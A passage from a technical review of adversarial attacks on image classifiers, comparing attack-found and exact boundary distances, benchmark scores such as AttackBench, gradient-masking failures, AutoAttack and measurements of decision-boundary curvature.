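This weakens the practical case for turning PGD into a minimum-norm attack by searching over budgets, because PGD is most likely to fail at the budget where the search should end. More random starts should recover some of the misses, since Tjeng and colleagues used a single start in their distance analysis. They warn that a network could look robust to PGD without being robust if training placed many boundary points just inside the budget.

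### Seven attacks on eighteen networks

Marro and Lombardi ran the largest of these comparisons, using 2,241 MNIST images and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images and measuring distance in L-infinity. For each dataset, they trained three small architectures in three ways: normally, adversarially, and adversarially with extra terms and pruning that make exact solving easier. The 18 networks had between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters. Their accuracy on unattacked images was 84% to 96% on MNIST but only 32% to 56% on CIFAR-10, far below what larger networks achieve.

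The pool contained six gradient-based attacks (BIM, PGD, FGSM, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and Brendel-Bethge) and uniform random noise, which uses no gradient. Marro and Lombardi made every attack return the closest adversarial example it had found, and searched over perturbation budgets for BIM, PGD, FGSM and the noise. For each image, they kept the best result from the pool and used it to limit the region searched by the exact solver, Tjeng and colleagues' MIPVerify. The solver first ran for up to 120 seconds, and if it had found a solution without proving it optimal, it ran again for up to two hours. The whole process took about 45,000 core-hours.

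With thorough settings, the pool's distances were on average 4.09% too long on MNIST and 2.21% too long on CIFAR-10. With faster settings, they were 4.65% and 2.04% too long. A straight line fitted between the pool's distances and the exact ones had an average R-squared of 0.990 to 0.998, depending on the dataset and settings, where 1 is a perfect fit. The pool's errors are therefore predictable enough to correct for, which suits Marro and Lombardi's proposal to use attacks to check robustness. The high R-squared is weaker evidence that the distances are accurate, because an attack that always overestimated the distance by half would also score 1.

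Marro and Lombardi left out the images for which the solver couldn't prove its answer optimal, an average of 12% per network on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10. On one CIFAR-10 network, it proved optimality for only 56% of the images. If attacks also do worse on the omitted images, the published errors are too low. There is little sign of this in the networks where the solver finished every image. It did so on the smallest CIFAR-10 architecture under all three types of training, and the pool's error there was still only 2.1% to 3.1%.

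The individual attacks did much worse than the pool. The table gives the average overestimate with thorough settings for each attack alone and for the pool without that attack.

| Attack | Alone, MNIST | Alone, CIFAR-10 | Pool without it, MNIST | Pool without it, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 10.9% | 20.0% | 4.35% | 2.21% |
| PGD | 11.0% | 19.4% | 4.26% | 2.50% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% | 4.65% | 3.83% |
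| Brendel-Bethge | 18.5% | 509% | 6.76% | 2.54% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% | 4.33% | 4.02% |
| FGSM | 44.4% | 31.8% | 4.09% | 2.21% |
| Uniform noise | 414% | 1,207% | 4.09% | 2.21% |

No attack was best on both datasets. DeepFool was the most accurate on CIFAR-10 but the least accurate of the iterative attacks on MNIST. BIM found no adversarial example for 8% of the CIFAR-10 images. Brendel-Bethge's very large error on CIFAR-10 is probably due to its settings, because the error fell to 51% with the faster settings, which used a learning rate 100 times larger. An attack that starts far from the image and takes tiny steps may run out of steps before it gets back near the image.

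Removing Brendel-Bethge from the pool nevertheless raised the error on MNIST from 4.09% to 6.76%, more than removing any other attack did. It is the only gradient attack of the six that starts on the wrong side of the boundary, which fits the idea that attacks with different starting points miss on different images. Removing BIM hardly changed the error, presumably because PGD does nearly the same thing.

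For all six architectures, the pool's error was larger on the adversarially trained network than on the normally trained one. It rose from 1.6% to 4.4% on one CIFAR-10 architecture and from 4.5% to 8.8% on one MNIST architecture. In Carlini and colleagues' comparison, adversarial training barely changed the error, which went from 12.3% to 11.2% on the 35 shared problems. Neither result fits well with the argument that adversarial training flattens the boundary and so makes attacks more accurate. One possible reason is that adversarial training also moves the boundary farther away, so more ReLUs can switch before an attack reaches it.

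### The right distance at the wrong point

None of these three studies reports how far an attack's crossing point is from the exact one, or how often an untargeted attack ends in the same class as the exact solution. Carlini and colleagues come closest by describing the local minima, but they fixed the target class in advance. Marro and Lombardi say that their purpose requires only the distance.

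Their distances still contain some evidence about the points. If all the attacks had ended at the same point on every image, the pool would have done no better than its best member. But on MNIST the best single attack's perturbations were 10.9% too long and the pool's were only 4.1% too long, so different attacks must have ended at different points on many images. Some may have crossed the boundary at the same point and stopped at different distances beyond it, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because BIM, PGD and FGSM all used a search to shrink their budgets.

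An attack can get the distance nearly right and still find a different point on the boundary. If the boundary is flat and its weights follow a Gaussian distribution, a perturbation that is 5% longer in L-infinity than the shortest one can move up to 17% of the pixel values in the opposite direction, provided they are the ones with the smallest weights. On a real network, a perturbation that is 5% too long could also reach a separate stretch of boundary that belongs to another class.

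In L-infinity, an attack that matches the solver's distance exactly may still have found a different boundary point, because the nearest point need not be unique. If a pixel has no effect on the margin, as may be true of some pixels near the edge of an MNIST image, the solver can set it to any value within the budget. A fair comparison would have to ignore such pixels, or at least compare the classes reached. It could use UG100, a dataset Marro and Lombardi released that contains the adversarial examples from both the solver and the attacks. They suggest using it to study why attacks fall short of the optimum.

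### Larger networks

Exact distances still take a lot of computation. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes a choice between approximate verifiers and complete ones that need more computation. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. But the competition compares verifiers with each other, and a verifier can do well on such benchmarks without computing the distance to the boundary.

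Approximate verifiers give a distance within which no adversarial example exists, and an attack gives a distance at which one does. The true boundary distance lies between them, but the gap doesn't show which estimate is further off. On small MNIST networks not trained to be verifiable, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best certified L-infinity distance was less than half the true one. If the true distance were 0.10, such a verifier might certify less than 0.05 while an attack found an example at 0.11. Most of the gap would then come from the verifier, and the attack would overestimate the distance by only 10%.

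Their larger residual network for CIFAR-10 gives a tighter comparison. At a budget of 8/255, the exact error was between 77.29% and 77.60%, and the error under PGD was 76.52%. The network misclassified 72.93% of images without any attack. Of the remaining images that could be fooled within this budget, PGD fooled between 77% and 82%, about the same share as on the MNIST networks with budgets of 0.2 and 0.3. But this network's training made it unusually easy to verify, so the result may not carry over to ordinary networks of the same size. For those, benchmarks such as AttackBench replace the exact distance with the shortest one that any attack has found.

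## Benchmarks and failures of attacks on large networks

On large networks, researchers can only compare attacks with one another. The best fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks find perturbations of almost the same size when gradients are informative. But when gradients are misleading, one attack may fool a network on nearly every image while a similar attack fails on most of them.

### AttackBench and its score

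For the May 2025 version of AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues tested all 102 attack implementations on five CIFAR-10 networks and a selection of them on four ImageNet networks, some undefended and some adversarially trained. They used each implementation's default settings and allowed a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. A minimum-norm attack can use them all in a single run of about 1,000 steps, while a fixed-budget attack has to divide them among ten runs at different perturbation budgets. AttackBench keeps the smallest successful perturbation found during the attack, even if the attack's own code would return a different one.

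The score compares two curves of accuracy against perturbation size. One uses the distances that the attack found. The other, the reference, uses the shortest distance that any implementation found for each image. If *a* is the accuracy without an attack, ε₀ is the size at which the reference accuracy reaches zero, and *A* and *A*\* are the areas under the attack's curve and the reference curve up to ε₀, then

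score = (*a*ε₀ − *A*) / (*a*ε₀ − *A*\*)

An attack scores 100% if it matches the reference on every image and 0% if it finds no adversarial examples within ε₀. AttackBench averages the scores over the networks.

Suppose a network classifies three images correctly and the shortest known distances are 1, 2 and 5, so ε₀ is 5. Each image contributes ε₀ minus its distance, or zero if the distance exceeds ε₀. The reference total is 4 + 3 + 0 = 7. An attack that finds distances of 1, 3 and 5 totals 4 + 2 + 0 = 6 and scores 6/7, or 86%. An attack that finds every distance 10% too long scores 96%, and one that doubles every distance scores 57%.

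The hardest image strongly affects the result. If the third image were at a distance of 50 instead of 5, the attack that doubles every distance would score 97%. A score of 97% therefore doesn't mean that an attack's perturbations are 3% too long, and scores on different networks or in different norms aren't directly comparable.

The table gives average scores on the five CIFAR-10 networks, using a strong implementation of each attack.

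| Attack | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|
| DDN | 92.9% | – |
| APGD | 92.9% | 97.5% |
| APGD aimed at several classes in turn | 92.2% | 97.6% |
| FMN | 90.8% | 90.4% |
| PGD | 83.0% | 93.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 81.8% | 63.0% |
| DeepFool | 40.6% | 46.8% |
| FGSM (a plain gradient step in L2) | 38.2% | 62.9% |

With a search over budgets, the fixed-budget attack APGD ties with the minimum-norm attack DDN in L2 and beats FMN, another minimum-norm attack, in L-infinity. This is good evidence that the two families solve nearly the same objective in practice. In L2, the best attacks of the two families are level, while PGD and APGD, both fixed-budget attacks, are about 10 points apart. In L-infinity, the best fixed-budget attack leads the best minimum-norm attack by about 7 points, compared with 4 points between PGD and APGD. The Carlini-Wagner attack may do better with more computation, because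 Cinà and colleagues had to fit its search for the constant *c* into the 2,000 passes, while most implementations use 10,000 steps for each of several runs.

In L0, σ-zero led with 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet. In L1, PDPGD, a minimum-norm attack, led on CIFAR-10 with 93.2%, and APGD led on ImageNet with 98%. In L-infinity, the targeted version of APGD led on ImageNet with 99.2%. Nearly all the top attacks normalise the gradient, so its length doesn't determine their step size. None of the winners uses a fixed step size.

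### Differences between implementations

Two implementations of the same attack can differ more in score than two different attacks do. In L1 on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code scored 90.9%, while the ART library's version scored about 26%. ART's version runs five random starts by default instead of one, so it used up its passes before it could try small budgets. On ImageNet in L2, the original APGD code scored 36.2% and the AdvLib library's version scored 95.9%. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original uses cross-entropy by default and AdvLib uses the rescaled margin, but they didn't test changing the loss alone.

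Some published scores also don't fit the formula. The APGD code in the TorchAttacks library made one forward pass and no backward passes on the undefended CIFAR-10 network, and fooled the network on none of the images it had classified correctly. The formula gives 0%, but the benchmark lists about 66%. When the same code attacked one image at a time instead of a batch, it scored 98.5% in L-infinity. The scores in the table above come from runs that succeeded on at least 88% of images on every network, which limits this problem but may not remove it.

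The Brendel-Bethge attack ranks near the bottom for a similar reason. It computed no gradients on the undefended network in L2, so its low score is weak evidence about the method.

A high score also doesn't prove that an attack found the nearest boundary point. On the small networks with exact solutions, even the shortest distance found by a pool of attacks was a few percent longer than the true minimum. AttackBench takes its reference distance from a much larger pool, which may come closer, but the reference will still be too long if every attack misses the same nearby part of the boundary.

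### An attack that uses no gradients

If gradient attacks find similar distances, it could be because they all follow gradients or because the nearest boundary is at that distance. An attack that doesn't use gradients can help separate these explanations. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced one in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that uses only the network's predicted label.

The Boundary Attack starts from random noise that the network assigns to a wrong class. At each step it moves sideways in a random direction, keeping the same distance from the original image, and then moves slightly towards that image. It keeps the new point only if the label is still wrong. If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the sideways moves, about half of them should still be misclassified, so the attack shortens its steps when far fewer are.

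The table gives the median squared L2 distance per pixel value, in the units shown in each heading. FGSM used the smallest step that worked on each image.

| Attack | MNIST (10⁻³) | CIFAR-10 (10⁻⁶) | VGG-19 (10⁻⁷) | ResNet-50 (10⁻⁸) | Inception-v3 (10⁻⁸) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42 | 25 | 10 | 100 | 97 |
| DeepFool | 4.3 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 2.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 22 | 7.6 |
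| Boundary Attack | 3.6 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 10 | 6.5 |

The last three networks classify ImageNet images. The distances are squared, which exaggerates the differences in length. On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack's median perturbation was about 15% longer than DeepFool's and about a third shorter than Carlini-Wagner's. The Boundary Attack had the shortest median on CIFAR-10 and the second shortest on the other four networks. The Carlini-Wagner attack ran with its default settings, so its ImageNet results may understate how well it can perform.

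Similar distances are therefore weak evidence of a shared gradient mechanism, since an attack that uses no gradients finds them too. They suggest that the distance is a property of the network that quite different searches can estimate. The gradient mainly reduces computation. On ResNet-50, DeepFool needed about 7 forward and 37 backward passes per image, while the Boundary Attack needed 1.2 million forward passes. Each move that the Boundary Attack accepts or rejects reveals a little about which way the boundary faces, so the attack gradually collects from labels some of the information that a gradient gives at once.

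The medians also do not show that the attacks cross the boundary at the same point. When Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on one image, the runs ended at essentially two different points, at similar distances from the image.

### When the gradient disappears

If attacks share a mechanism, they should fail on the same images among those that have adversarial examples within the perturbation budget. Every attack fails on the remaining images, whatever its mechanism, so the informative cases are those where one attack fails and another succeeds.

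Many such cases come from gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes shattered gradients, which are missing or wrong because some operation has no usable derivative, from stochastic gradients, which vary because the defence is random. Gradients can also explode or vanish, often because a defence feeds the network's output back into it many times.

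Defensive distillation can disable a gradient-based attack simply by making the logits larger. The method divides the logits by a temperature *T* during training but not during use, so the softmax function receives numbers about *T* times as large as it did in training. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the gradient of the margin *m* multiplied by −1/(1 + e^*m*). For a margin of 5, that factor is about −0.007, which is large enough to compute and doesn't affect the attack's direction. If *T* = 100 raises the margin to 500, the factor is about −10⁻²¹⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. FGSM then takes the sign of zero and leaves the input unchanged.

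The boundary is still nearby when FGSM fails on a distilled network. On MNIST, Brendel and colleagues found that the Boundary Attack's median perturbation was only about 8% larger on the distilled network than on the ordinary one. On CIFAR-10 it was about 50% larger, so distillation may have moved the boundary somewhat there, but far less than FGSM's failure would suggest.

### The same network, a different loss

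In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) re-ran and repaired the attacks behind several flawed evaluations. The table gives the accuracy left under each attack on 100 images, with an L-infinity budget of 0.5 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Two of the defences can reject suspicious images, so an attack on them also has to avoid rejection.

| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, rescaled margin | Repaired attack |
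|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| *k*-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector from "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

The two APGD columns use the same optimiser with different losses. Changing the loss changed the outcome on at least 99 of the 100 images for the distilled network and at least 65 for the detector, but in opposite directions. The rescaled margin still works on the distilled network because it uses the logits directly. On the detector, it led to images that the defence rejected. In deep neural rejection, the logits far from the training data are nearly equal, so the rescaled margin divides by a number close to zero and stops being useful.

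These results are evidence against the claim that attacks follow the same signal, at least as computers calculate it. In exact arithmetic with two classes, the cross-entropy and margin gradients lie along the same line even on a distilled network, but in practice one of them is computed as zero.

Other repairs changed the gradient itself. The *k*-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so its output jumps whenever the set of winners changes. Pintor and colleagues averaged the gradient over 2,000 random points near the image, kept the best point on the path and took more steps, which reduced accuracy from 67% to 9%. Another defence compresses images as JPEGs, a step with no usable derivative. The repaired attack used an approximate derivative instead and aimed for a high-confidence misclassification, which reduced accuracy from 74% to 1%.

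They also found failures caused by a programming error in widely used PGD code rather than by the attack method itself. Four popular libraries returned the last point on the attack's path even if the network classified it correctly and an earlier point had fooled the network. On the *k*-winners-take-all network, this error hid an adversarial example for 23% of the images.

### The length of the step

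The ensemble diversity defense kept 48% accuracy in its original evaluation, which used ten PGD steps. Increasing the number of steps to 100 reduced its accuracy to 0%. The original attack had been moving in a useful direction but stopped too early.

The size of each step can matter even more. AttackBench includes a *k*-winners-take-all network, and the table compares L2 scores on it with scores on two other CIFAR-10 networks.

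| Attack | Undefended | Adversarially trained | *k*-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | 97.9% | 96.0% | 92.8% |
| DDN | 98.0% | 96.6% | 83.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 95.8% | 94.4% | 67.3% |
| One gradient step | 45.5% | 35.9% | 38.6% |
| FAB | 96.9% | 95.6% | 1.2% |
| DeepFool | 67.2% | 50.0% | 0.9% |

FAB did about as well as DDN on the first two networks but failed almost completely on the third. DeepFool changed the label of every image on the third network, but its perturbations were so large that it received almost no credit. A single gradient step, the crudest attack in the table, did far better there than FAB or DeepFool.

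The likely reason is that DeepFool and FAB use the gradient to estimate the distance to the boundary, and the gradient reflects only how the network changes between jumps. If the margin is 1 and falls at a rate of only 0.1 between jumps, the linear estimate of the distance is 10, even if one large jump would change the label at a distance of 0.5. The single-step attack avoids this error because it uses only the gradient's direction and searches for the length. APGD and DDN also set their step lengths independently of the gradient's length. Cinà and colleagues don't test this explanation directly, but it fits the pattern across the table.

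The reference distance may be too long on this network, because AttackBench ran the attacks with their default settings, and APGD's defaults don't include the averaging that Pintor and colleagues needed for their best result.

### Unbalanced logits and the starting point

An attack can also fail when the gradient is neither missing nor noisy. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, describe networks on which lowering the correct class's logit and raising a rival's require opposite changes to the input. Suppose that raising one pixel value lowers the correct class's logit at a rate of 3 and the rival's at a rate of 1. The margin between them then falls at a rate of 2, so the attack raises the pixel value. If the correct class's logit soon levels off, the attack gets stuck on the correct side of the boundary. Lowering the pixel value might have worked, because the rival's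 logit would rise and could eventually overtake the correct class's.

Their remedy, the Margin Decomposition (MD) attack, either raises the rival class's logit or lowers the correct class's logit for the first 20 of 100 steps, switching between the two from one restart to the next. For the remaining steps, it optimizes the full margin, which is the difference between the two logits. Ma and colleagues compare the first stage to choosing a better starting point.

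The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. All six networks had some form of adversarial training. "CW" is the L-infinity version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which follows the gradient of the margin. ODI first moves the image to vary the logits, then follows the same gradient.

| Training method | PGD | CW | ODI | MD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 73.12% | 50.85% | 45.07% | 36.46% |
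| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 69.56% | 44.89% | 42.16% | 36.65% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.61% | 60.68% | 46.32% | 39.91% | 34.19% |
| JARN-AT1 | 19.36% | 50.15% | 19.73% | 17.32% | 16.55% |
| Standard adversarial training | 45.32% | 51.49% | 47.23% | 44.70% | 44.45% |
| Robust WideResNet | 64.98% | 64.28% | 64.76% | 62.91% | 62.54% |

In the first three rows, changing the loss from cross-entropy (PGD) to the margin (CW) made almost no difference. Changing the starting point as well (ODI) lowered accuracy by a further 14 to 25 percentage points. Ordinary random restarts can't explain the gain over PGD, because PGD and ODI both had five. On JARN-AT1, which trains the input gradient to resemble natural images, CW was the only attack in the table to fail badly. ODI succeeded there with the same loss, so the loss alone wasn't the cause.

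Ma and colleagues suspected label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct class less than full probability and to share the rest among the other classes. When they added it to ordinary training, accuracy under PGD rose from 0% to 10.86%, but accuracy under MD stayed at 0%. When they added it to standard adversarial training, accuracy rose from 45.32% to 51.15% under PGD and fell slightly under MD, from 44.70% to 44.54%. Label smoothing had made the networks harder to attack with PGD without making them more robust.

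The starting point also affects minimum-norm attacks. When Brendel and colleagues tested the Brendel-Bethge attack in 2019, they tuned every attack for each image and ran each setting five times. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the median L2 distances were 0.75 for Carlini-Wagner, 0.73 for DDN and 0.72 for Brendel-Bethge. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, the medians were 3.24, 1.59 and 1.15. Staying near the boundary may have helped Brendel-Bethge. But the starting point can explain only part of the MNIST gap between Brendel-Bethge and Carlini-Wagner, because DDN also starts at the image, as Carlini-Wagner does, and its median distance was about half of Carlini-Wagner's.

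### Why AutoAttack combines unlike attacks

No single loss, step rule or starting point works on all these networks. AutoAttack therefore runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. Two are versions of APGD, one with cross-entropy and the other with the rescaled margin. The third is FAB, a minimum-norm attack. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes to square patches and needs only the network's scores, so masked gradients don't affect it.

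Results from Ma and colleagues show that the benefit of combining different attacks depends on the network. On the robust WideResNet, accuracy was 62.55% under the targeted version of APGD with the rescaled margin and 62.54% under the whole of AutoAttack, so the other attacks fooled the network on roughly one more image in 10,000. On the network with sensible adversarial training, the figures were 35.94% and 34.19%, a difference of about 175 images. Another run of the same attack might have fooled the network on some of these, but the contrast suggests that the attacks' failures overlap much less on networks with unbalanced gradients.

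Ma and colleagues also built an ensemble by replacing Square Attack and targeted APGD in AutoAttack with two MD attacks. Its results differed from AutoAttack's by at most 0.4 percentage points on all 17 networks, although single attacks differed by more than 20 points on some of them. Both ensembles include cross-entropy APGD and FAB, however, so their results are not fully independent.

An ensemble can still miss adversarial examples when all its members have the same weakness. The *k*-winners-take-all network kept at least 28% accuracy under each of the two APGD attacks, compared with 9% under the attack that averaged gradients. Pintor and colleagues didn't run AutoAttack's other two members in that test. RobustBench, a public ranking of defences that uses AutoAttack, flags an evaluation as suspect if the gradient-free Square Attack leaves lower accuracy than the gradient attacks. Pintor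 and colleagues warn that this flag can miss flawed evaluations, because finding adversarial examples is harder without gradients.

They recommend checking the attack's progress. One of their tests removes the limit on the perturbation's size. An attack with no limit can turn any image into one from another class, so a failure means the attack got stuck. They ran this test with APGD on ten images for each of six published robust networks, and it failed on two to ten of them. But passing every test doesn't prove that a network is robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, make the same point about an older list of five warning signs, which researchers had begun to treat as a conclusive test for gradient masking.

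### Faster convergence on adversarially trained networks

A robust network isn't necessarily hard for attacks to make progress on. In *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword*, Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021) ran DeepFool on two ResNet-50 networks, using 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images.

| Network | Median iterations | Most iterations | L2 size of perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
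| Normally trained | 4 | 15 | 0.209 |
| Adversarially trained | 2 | 4 | 3.618 |

On the adversarially trained network, DeepFool had to move the image about 17 times as far as on the normal one but needed half as many iterations. Rahmati and colleagues attribute the lower number of iterations to the network's more linear output, which makes each linear estimate more accurate. They also compared GeoDA and HSJA, two attacks that use only the predicted labels. GeoDA, which is based on the assumption that the boundary is nearly flat, did about as well as HSJA on the normal network but found much smaller perturbations on the adversarially trained one with the same number of queries.

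DeepFool was the only gradient attack in the study. An attack that reaches the boundary in fewer iterations doesn't necessarily reach the nearest point on it. On AttackBench's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool scored 50.0% in L2 and DDN scored 96.6%, which means many of DeepFool's perturbations were still much larger than necessary.

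## Measurements of the boundary's shape near inputs

A trained network's decision boundary is close to CIFAR-10 images in dozens of mutually perpendicular directions. The boundary bends more in those directions than in random ones, and adversarial training flattens it. Any gradient attack could exploit this shape, but it also allows two attacks to find perturbations of similar length that point in quite different directions.

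### Principal curvature

An image with *n* pixel values has a decision boundary of *n* − 1 dimensions, which can bend by a different amount in each. To measure the bending at a boundary point, choose a direction *t* of length 1 that runs along the boundary, take the margin's second derivative in that direction, and divide it by the length of the margin's gradient:

curvature along *t* = *t*·(∇²*m*)*t* / ‖∇*m*‖

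Here ∇²*m* is the matrix of the margin's second derivatives. The division is needed because doubling every logit doubles the gradient and the second derivatives without moving the boundary.

To get the principal curvatures, we restrict this matrix to directions along the boundary, find its eigenvalues, and divide them by the gradient's length. The principal curvatures include the strongest bend towards the image and the strongest bend away from it, and the curvature in any other direction is a weighted average of them. There are 3,071 of them for a CIFAR-10 image.

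If the margin is 2 − 2*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂² − 0.8*x*₃² and the image is at the origin, the nearest boundary point is (1, 0, 0). The gradient there has length 2, and the second derivatives along *x*₂ and *x*₃ are 1 and −1.6. Dividing these by the gradient's length gives principal curvatures of 0.5 and −0.8. The boundary is shaped like a saddle, bulging towards the image along *x*₂ and curving around it along *x*₃.

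The boundary's curvature determines how much an attack's direction can differ from the best one without its perturbation getting much longer. The table gives the angle between the shortest perturbation and one that is 5% longer.

| Boundary | Curvature | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Along *x*₂ | 0.5 | 14° |
| Flat, for comparison | 0 | 18° |
| Along *x*₃ | −0.8 | 36° |

Two attacks that stray to opposite sides along *x*₃ would find perturbations of the same length, both within 5% of the minimum, but 73 degrees apart. How far apart such perturbations can point depends on the curvature multiplied by the boundary distance. As this product approaches −1, the boundary near its closest point increasingly resembles a sphere centred on the image, so an attack could find almost the right distance while its perturbation could point almost anywhere along that part of the boundary.

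### Fifty perpendicular directions

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) measured how many directions lead to a nearby boundary. It used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, and compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each of two networks, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16.

For each image they looked for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and continued until they had 50. Each search minimised

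1/*L*(*x* + δ) + *c*‖δ‖

where *L* is the cross-entropy loss, ‖δ‖ is the perturbation's L2 length and a binary search sets the constant *c*. The perturbation also had to change the label, keep every pixel value between 0 and 1, and be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The search found 50 directions for every image.

The table gives the accuracy of the two ResNet-50 networks after a perturbation of a given L2 size along the first, second or tenth direction.

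| L2 size | Natural, 1st | Natural, 2nd | Natural, 10th | Adversarial, 1st | Adversarial, 2nd | Adversarial, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 62.86% | 83.82% | 86.29% | 90.83% | 90.83% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 4.76% | 10.48% | 79.93% | 89.01% | 90.83% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 84.47% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 36.33% | 54.5% | 73.57% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.72% | 5.45% | 17.26% |

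The networks classified all 100 images correctly, but the published accuracies start at 95.25% and 90.83%, so these figures appear to be counts rescaled by each network's overall accuracy. If so, the natural network's boundary was within 0.25 of 98 images along the first direction and 89 images along the tenth. Most images therefore have at least ten perpendicular perturbations that change the label and are small enough to be hard to see.

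This is why attacks can find perturbations of similar length in different directions, although some are longer than others. A rough interpolation of the natural network's results gives median lengths of 0.11, 0.14 and 0.17 along the first, second and tenth directions, so the tenth is about 50% longer than the first. DeepFool's error on a normally trained WideResNet was larger than this difference, so the perturbation it found could be at right angles to the shortest one.

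When attacks find perturbations whose lengths agree to within a few percent, the directions can differ less, but still considerably. If the boundary between the first two directions were part of an ellipse with half-axes of 0.11 and 0.14, a perturbation 5% longer than the shortest could point about 31 degrees away from it.

The fifty directions are also evidence that the boundary is not flat at this scale. If each of the nine wrong classes had one flat boundary, an exact search without pixel limits would find at most nine directions. Each perturbation it found would rule out one class, because any direction perpendicular to all the perturbations so far would run parallel to that class's boundary. An inexact search could find more, but only if its early perturbations were far too long. For example, if ten perpendicular perturbations of equal length all reach one flat boundary, the nearest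 point on that boundary is less than a third as far away. An error that large is unlikely, since Paiton and colleagues report that their shortest distances match earlier estimates on average.

To measure the boundary between the fifty directions, they also drew 100 random directions in the subspace that the fifty span and located the boundary along each by binary search. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly as they added dimensions, and more slowly than the number of dimensions. In a few cases the boundary was much farther away between two of the original directions than along either of them.

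These averages probably understate the distance to the boundary. Paiton and colleagues counted a direction only if it reached the boundary before any pixel value left the allowed range. This kept as few as 40% of the directions for the natural network and 60% for the adversarially trained one, and the boundary may be far away in many of the excluded directions.

They conclude that adversarial examples are neither isolated points, as Szegedy and colleagues had suggested, nor the product of sharp spikes in the boundary. For CIFAR-10, the first claim is well supported. The second depends on the other 3,022 dimensions, because a region can be wide in fifty directions and very thin in the rest.

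The pattern is much weaker on MNIST. Paiton and colleagues describe their MNIST results as largely consistent with those on CIFAR-10, but at an L2 size of 2 the natural network's accuracy was 1.77% along the first direction, 47.91% along the third and 93.55% along the tenth. For more than 95% of the images, the search found fewer than 30 directions. Most MNIST pixel values are close to 0 or 1, which limits how the search can change them. Short perturbations may cross the boundary in far fewer directions on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

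These subspaces would suit the first section's test for shared features, which measures whether perturbations from different attacks fall within a known subspace far more than random ones do. On average, a random perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image has 1.6% of its squared length in any given fifty-dimensional subspace. Paiton and colleagues used only their own attack, so they did not run this test. Each of their subspaces also belongs to a single image, whereas Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues described one low-dimensional subspace for many images together. The single-image subspaces do not show whether a perturbation transfers to another network.

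### Where the boundary bends

A ReLU network has no useful second derivatives, so Paiton and colleagues retrained their ResNet-50 networks with ELU, a smooth activation function. They report that this hardly affected accuracy. They then computed principal curvatures for each of 50 images at the boundary points along the image's first ten directions.

Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures, so the boundary is shaped more like the saddle in the worked example than like a dome or a bowl. The curvatures were larger within the subspace of adversarial directions than within random subspaces, and larger at boundary points between an image and its adversarial example than at boundary points between two test images.

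On the naturally trained network, the average curvature near images tended to be negative, both in the full input space and within the adversarial subspace. Paiton and colleagues define positive curvature as bowing towards the image, so negative curvature means that the boundary curves around the image, as we would expect if it is close in many perpendicular directions. The sign is in some doubt, however, because they also write that the closest boundary point can have positive curvature only if the radius of curvature exceeds its distance from the image. Under their definition, that limit applies to negative curvature, as in the earlier ellipse example.

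Adversarial training flattened the boundary more near images than halfway between them. The difference between the two networks was much clearer within adversarial subspaces than within random ones. The larger WideResNet gave similar results, but the test required so much computation that it covered only ten images, with eight directions per image. Training method affected distance and curvature far more than architecture did.

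Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, found the same flattening using a black-box attack that needs only the predicted label. At each iteration, the method fits a circle to the boundary in a plane that contains the image and two successive boundary points. A smaller circle means a larger curvature. On CIFAR-10, all seven adversarially robust WideResNets had lower curvature than the standard one at every distance measured, and roughly 3 to 15 times lower at L2 distances between 1 and 2. Three robust ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet also had lower curvature than their standard counterpart.

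This is useful support because the estimate needs no second derivatives and works on ReLU networks. But it comes from a different part of the boundary. Sun started the attack from a second image and recorded the curvature at distances of 1 to 6, while the natural network's boundary in the measurements above was within 0.5 of every image. A fitted circle also measures only how much the boundary bends, not the sign of the curvature.

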